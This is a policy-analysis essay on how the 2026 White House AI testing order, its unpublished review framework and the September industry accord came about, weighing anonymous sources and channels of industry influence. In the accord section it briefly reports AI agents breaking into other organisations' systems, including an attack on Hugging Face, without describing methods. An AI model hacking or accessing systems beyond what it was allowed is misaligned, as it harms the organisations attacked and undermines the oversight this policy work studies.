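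A sealed draft would help most with the hoop test, because it would prove that the ideas existed by the date it was sealed. It would not show that the official read the memo, or that nobody else had sent a similar one. An organisation could also seal 50 drafts and open only the three that came true. To prevent this, it should publish the number of drafts it has sealed and commit to opening all of them by a fixed date, after the relevant officials have left their posts.

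ControlAI could run a stronger test because it has hundreds of lawmakers to approach. It could list 200, brief 100 chosen by lottery in the spring, and brief the rest in the autumn. Hjort and colleagues ran a different form of this experiment with Brazilian mayors. If 30 lawmakers in the first group and 10 in the second had spoken about superintelligence in Parliament by the summer, the estimated effect of the briefings would be about 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.5. Lawmakers talk to each other, so some of the message would reach the second group, and the true effect would probably be larger than the estimate. CeSIA cannot run this experiment with only three or four officials in Paris.

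## The White House testing framework and accord of 2026

There is no public log of who advised the Trump administration on AI in 2026, so most of what outsiders know comes from officials and executives who spoke to reporters anonymously. By their accounts, three technology figures stopped an order on testing new AI models in May, senior officials revived it within two weeks, and the head of Meta drafted the safety accord that followed in September. The role of research is less visible here than in Biden's order, although test results seem to have mattered.

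### From Mythos to a signed order

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos, because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. The company shared it with the government and a small group of technology and financial firms, according to Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

The White House had spent more than a year removing restrictions on AI. By about the start of May, it was considering an order to vet new models before their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, which partly relays reporting by The New York Times. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not have the power to block them. On the record, a White House official said only that talk of an order was speculation.

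On 19 May the national cyber director's office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on the plan, as Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*. Under the draft, companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but that morning, with executives already travelling to the ceremony, he postponed the signing indefinitely. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and would do nothing to endanger America's lead over China.

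Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had talked the White House out of the draft order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. According to Kahn, Politico then reported that Sacks had warned Trump that voluntary vetting would work like a licence and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. The industry was divided, since OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the draft.

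WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits the revival to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who worked with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Executives at several large AI companies also told officials that they could not put off a framework forever, because the models kept getting more powerful. Sacks joined the decisive meeting on 1 June by phone. Trump approved the order that night, once he felt enough of the industry accepted a 30-day review, and signed it the next day.

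The signed order asks companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. It also tells agencies to develop tests of models' hacking abilities and set up a clearinghouse for information about software flaws, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

The signed text was largely the same as an earlier draft that The Washington Post had obtained, apart from a shorter review, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. Outsiders can rarely compare drafts like this. The comparison shows that opponents achieved at most a 12-day delay and a review 60 days shorter in those last days. They may have achieved more before then, because the options in early May had included a formal government review, and by 21 May the draft was voluntary.

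It is less clear which argument persuaded Trump. WIRED's sources said that Sacks and some AI companies had called 90 days too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry. A 30-day review addresses that complaint but not the danger of a voluntary review turning into a licence, which was Sacks's main worry if Politico's account is right.

### What research reached officials

Neither WIRED nor Semafor mentions a research paper in its account of the order. The research most likely to have influenced it is testing that shows what a model can do. Wiles does not normally work on AI, but she was receptive to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Bessent could hardly have judged a language model's hacking skills himself, so test results very probably reached him, at least in summary. They may have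 come from Anthropic, a government laboratory or a bank.

Other tests, by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, both found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos, which made it harder to treat the danger as one company's problem. But Anthropic had announced the danger itself and was withholding Mythos because of it, so officials would probably have become alarmed even if no independent laboratory had tested either model.

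Officials acted because of Mythos, and existing arrangements help explain what they chose to do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body that survived the end of Biden's order, was already examining new models by agreement with their developers. The Commerce Department had just signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The order extended this routine, much as American cities found it easier to change a letter they already sent than to start a new one. Researchers had been recommending pre-release tests since at least 2023, so when an alarming model appeared, the idea was familiar and some of the staff were in place. That history makes conceptual use of their work likely, but the order cannot be credited to any single paper.

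Wiles is a veteran campaign strategist, so politics may have mattered to her as much as test results did. In the week Trump shelved the order, more than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged him to test and approve powerful models before their release. The next day the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing and 87 per cent wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its poll is not neutral evidence of public opinion, but anyone in the White House arguing for the order could have used it.

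Several other documents came too late to influence the June order. OpenAI published a plan for federal AI law on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI might have shown officials the plan earlier, but the order was nearly identical to the May draft, so the plan could have had little influence on it after that draft. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. The following month IFP, a Washington think tank, responded with 23 proposals, including at least $84 million a year for CAISI and a law on reporting AI incidents. These could still have affected the autumn's decisions.

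Vice President JD Vance provided a rarer kind of evidence in May 2025, when he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of an AI race between the United States and China. The ideas had therefore reached a very senior official a year before the order, so the claim that they influenced policy passes a hoop test.

There is little sign that *AI 2027* moved Vance towards regulation. Two months before the scenario appeared, he had told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In May 2026 members of his staff reportedly helped to stop the order, and in September he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The scenario could also leave a reader more afraid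 of losing the AI race than of the race itself. It may have changed how Vance thinks about AI, but his public positions look much the same as before.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to work out how the reviews would operate. On 4 August they showed the resulting framework to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Schwartz and Palazzolo, in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*, had described it beforehand as complete, citing five people. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called it the current draft and could not tell whether it was final. Newsquawk relays an Axios report, based on three people, that the White House did not plan to publish it.

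Outsiders know about the framework's contents only from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. The government then keeps each model in a secure environment for up to 30 days and logs who uses it. The company's own employees may have only limited access.

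Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be exempt. Nvidia gains when more developers build and run AI models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, favours open ones. He met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the framework became news, and Nvidia's staff took part in the meetings about it. This is weak, "straw in the wind" evidence that Nvidia won the exemption. Officials could have exempted open models without Nvidia's influence, because the ones that worry them most come from Chinese companies, which would not volunteer for an American review. Smaller American developers were not sure that the exemption helped them, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval.

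Security is a reasonable argument for keeping parts of such a framework secret. A company that knows the exact test can train its model to pass it. Hostile states would be interested in a list of the abilities that most alarm the government, and in the names of the trusted partners who receive new models early. If a review finds that a model can break into a power grid, the grid's operators need time to repair the flaw before anyone else hears of it. The June order addressed some of these risks by allowing officials to classify the tests that decide which models count, and left the decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

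These reasons apply to tests, targets and flaws, but they don't explain why the public cannot read the definition of a covered model, the duties of each agency or the rules for choosing trusted partners. Officials may also have wanted to avoid criticism or keep room to negotiate with companies. Chris McGuire, who helped design Biden's chip controls largely in private, called the secrecy "baffling" and wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. His objection carries some weight because he knows the arguments for secrecy firsthand. However, the chip controls became public when they took effect, and companies had to obey them.

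Secrecy also prevents the kind of research that Sheehan did on China's AI rules. Without the text, outsiders cannot trace a clause to an earlier proposal, check whether CAISI's scientists or Nvidia's lobbyists got what they wanted, or notice if officials treat two companies differently. Because the rules are voluntary, researchers may also have no fines or court cases from which to reconstruct them. Protect Democracy's lawsuit is one of the few ways to get the document. Officials could answer much of the objection by publishing the procedure now and the old tests later. Britain released its scientific advisers' minutes from March 2020 within about 11 weeks, during an emergency.

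It is doubtful that the system is really voluntary. Within two weeks of the order, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Companies will remember this when they decide whether to submit their next models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually opposes regulation, called the new system a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Sacks had reportedly predicted something similar, although the government used an older legal power to remove the models.

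### The accord of 29 September

AI models also broke into other organisations' systems that summer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. At a lunch on 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies agreed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended, but their companies did not sign.

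*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and the two discussed their concerns about AI regulation, according to *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (NDTV, 2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles the whole industry could accept, and sent other executives a draft before the lunch. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

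Four months after reportedly helping to stop a government review, Zuckerberg had written an alternative, an accord under which companies check themselves. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord sets no penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method.

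At first it had no deadlines either. On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim to have" board committees review their compliance by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may not learn what the auditor finds, because the accord does not require companies to publish the findings.

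### How far to trust the unnamed sources

Almost every claim about who persuaded whom relies on anonymous sources. Many articles repeated these claims, but the claims all came from a few original reports.

| Claim | Original report | Sources it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks got the May order shelved | Semafor | People "familiar with the matter", number not given |
| Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived it | WIRED | Unnamed sources; two officials for the main account of the signing |
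| The White House would not publish the framework | Axios | Three people |
| Zuckerberg started and drafted the accord | Gold | One person, with two more confirming |
| Zuckerberg was the accord's "chief architect" | Politico | Five people familiar with the meeting |

The number of sources matters less than whether they are independent. Politico's five sources may include some of Gold's three, and all of them may have heard the story from the same executive. Sources also choose what to reveal. WIRED's article presents the order as a victory for Wiles, which is how her allies would want to describe it.

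Public statements can be even more misleading. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government might license AI models as it licenses drugs. Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Anyone relying on that post would have counted her among the order's opponents. A White House spokesperson told Axios that Bessent and Cairncross were "working closely together", but unnamed sources in the same article described a deepening quarrel between them over who should lead the response.

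Zuckerberg very probably had a role in the accord, since two newsrooms reported it separately and Meta declined to comment when it could have denied the story. He also likely helped stop the May order, as he, Musk and Sacks are all said to have called Trump. What Sacks said to Trump is much less certain, because few people can have heard the conversation and each had a reason to describe it in a particular way.

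### Four layers and the corporate audit

The accord calls for four "layers of controls and audits" at each company. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. The layers resemble the three lines of defence, a model that AI governance researchers had recommended for years. In this model the managers who run an activity control its risks, specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. Jonas Schuett proposed in 2022 that AI companies adopt the model, and he also answered the White House's 2023 consultation on AI.

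But Schuett had borrowed the model from banks and other large companies, where it was already standard. Since 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, American law has required listed companies to have audit committees of independent directors.

| The accord | Three lines of defence | A large listed company's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models during training and deployment | First line: the managers in charge | Controls over financial reporting |
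| An internal team that checks the controls | Second line (risk and compliance) and third line (internal audit) | Internal audit |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Outside the three lines | External auditor |
| An independent committee of the board | The board, which receives the auditors' reports | Audit committee |

The accord matches ordinary accounting practice at least as well as it matches the research. It has one internal team where the three-lines model has two, and separating those two was one of the model's main points. Somebody working from Schuett's paper would probably have kept them separate, though a one-page text has little room for such distinctions.

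Zuckerberg also had a closer example in the privacy case that the Federal Trade Commission brought against Facebook, now Meta. In the 2019 settlement, the company agreed to pay $5 billion and to have a privacy programme, compliance officers to run it, an independent outside assessor and an independent privacy committee of the board. Those are nearly the same four layers, and Zuckerberg had worked under them for years. There is no direct evidence that he copied them, but he could have thought of this structure without reading any AI research.

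The similarity is therefore almost no evidence of whether research influenced the accord. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drafter who had read the auditing research would include these layers 80 per cent of the time, and one who knew only corporate practice 70 per cent. Finding the layers should then raise an initial 30 per cent belief in the research's influence to only about 33 per cent. Officials also thought in terms of established risk management. Jay Clayton, whom Trump put in charge of a new AI task force in October, pointed to its use at the Federal Reserve and at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

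The influence of research is easier to see in what the first layer tells companies to watch: cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the "alignment" of models "during training and deployment". Alignment and the idea of checking a product before it is finished would not have come from accounting. Both were common in AI safety research and then in the companies' own safety frameworks, which is very probably how they reached the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) suggests that the clause requiring that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" came more directly from that summer's incidents. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack may have helped executives understand the problem, but the attack would have put it on the agenda anyway.

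The accord also leaves out the most demanding part of the research, which the Seoul commitments of 2024 had included. Its four layers contain no risk threshold and no request that companies stop, only that they fix any problems. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but called it only "a start".

### Channels of industry influence

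Two years earlier, Wei, Ezell and colleagues had studied how the industry influences American AI policy for their paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewees saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most. Several of those channels are visible in the events of 2026.

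| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it means | Reported example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies define the problem and the likely solutions | Zuckerberg's draft of the accord |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying | The calls to Trump in May |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money shapes research | None |
| Information management | 9 | Companies choose what officials learn about their systems | Officials depend partly on companies' own tests |
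| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous or technically expert people | Chief executives settle the accord over lunch with the president |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies shape news coverage | None |

The numbers count the interviews in which a channel came up and don't measure the channel's strength. Academic capture and media capture would be hard to spot in a story about phone calls, so the two empty cells are weak evidence that they played no part.

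One interviewee from a technical research organisation thought that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments often defer to it. The events of 2026 fit this view. In May the industry was split and the order failed. In June Trump signed when he thought enough companies agreed, and in September Zuckerberg presented the accord as something "the whole industry could come to". Outside researchers had no comparable veto. Even on the president's council of science advisers, 12 of the first 13 members Trump appointed were technology executives or investors, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes corporate influence in government.

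Wei and colleagues call industry influence regulatory capture only when it produces a policy that harms the public interest. Influence need not do that, since companies often know things that officials need to know. Most of the study's interviewees did not think American AI policy had reached the point of capture in early 2024. The interviewees worried more about weak or absent rules than about leading companies using strict rules to burden smaller rivals, which is the usual accusation against Anthropic. One specifically feared that companies would limit regulation to self-regulation.

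The June order is a poor example of capture, because companies lobbied on both sides and the side that wanted government testing mostly won. The accord is a better example, since a company leader who had reportedly opposed government testing drafted the terms on which the industry would police itself. Having six companies with outside auditors is an improvement if Congress and the White House were going to do nothing, but the public may be worse off if the accord takes the place of a law.

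According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Clayton's task force, which has 120 days to report to Trump, is also considering whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches and hacking incidents to the government. IFP had recommended a law on incident reporting in August, but many people would have thought of one after that summer's attacks. If the task force drops the reporting requirement and cites the accord as the reason, that would be good evidence that the companies' promises had taken the place of a law.
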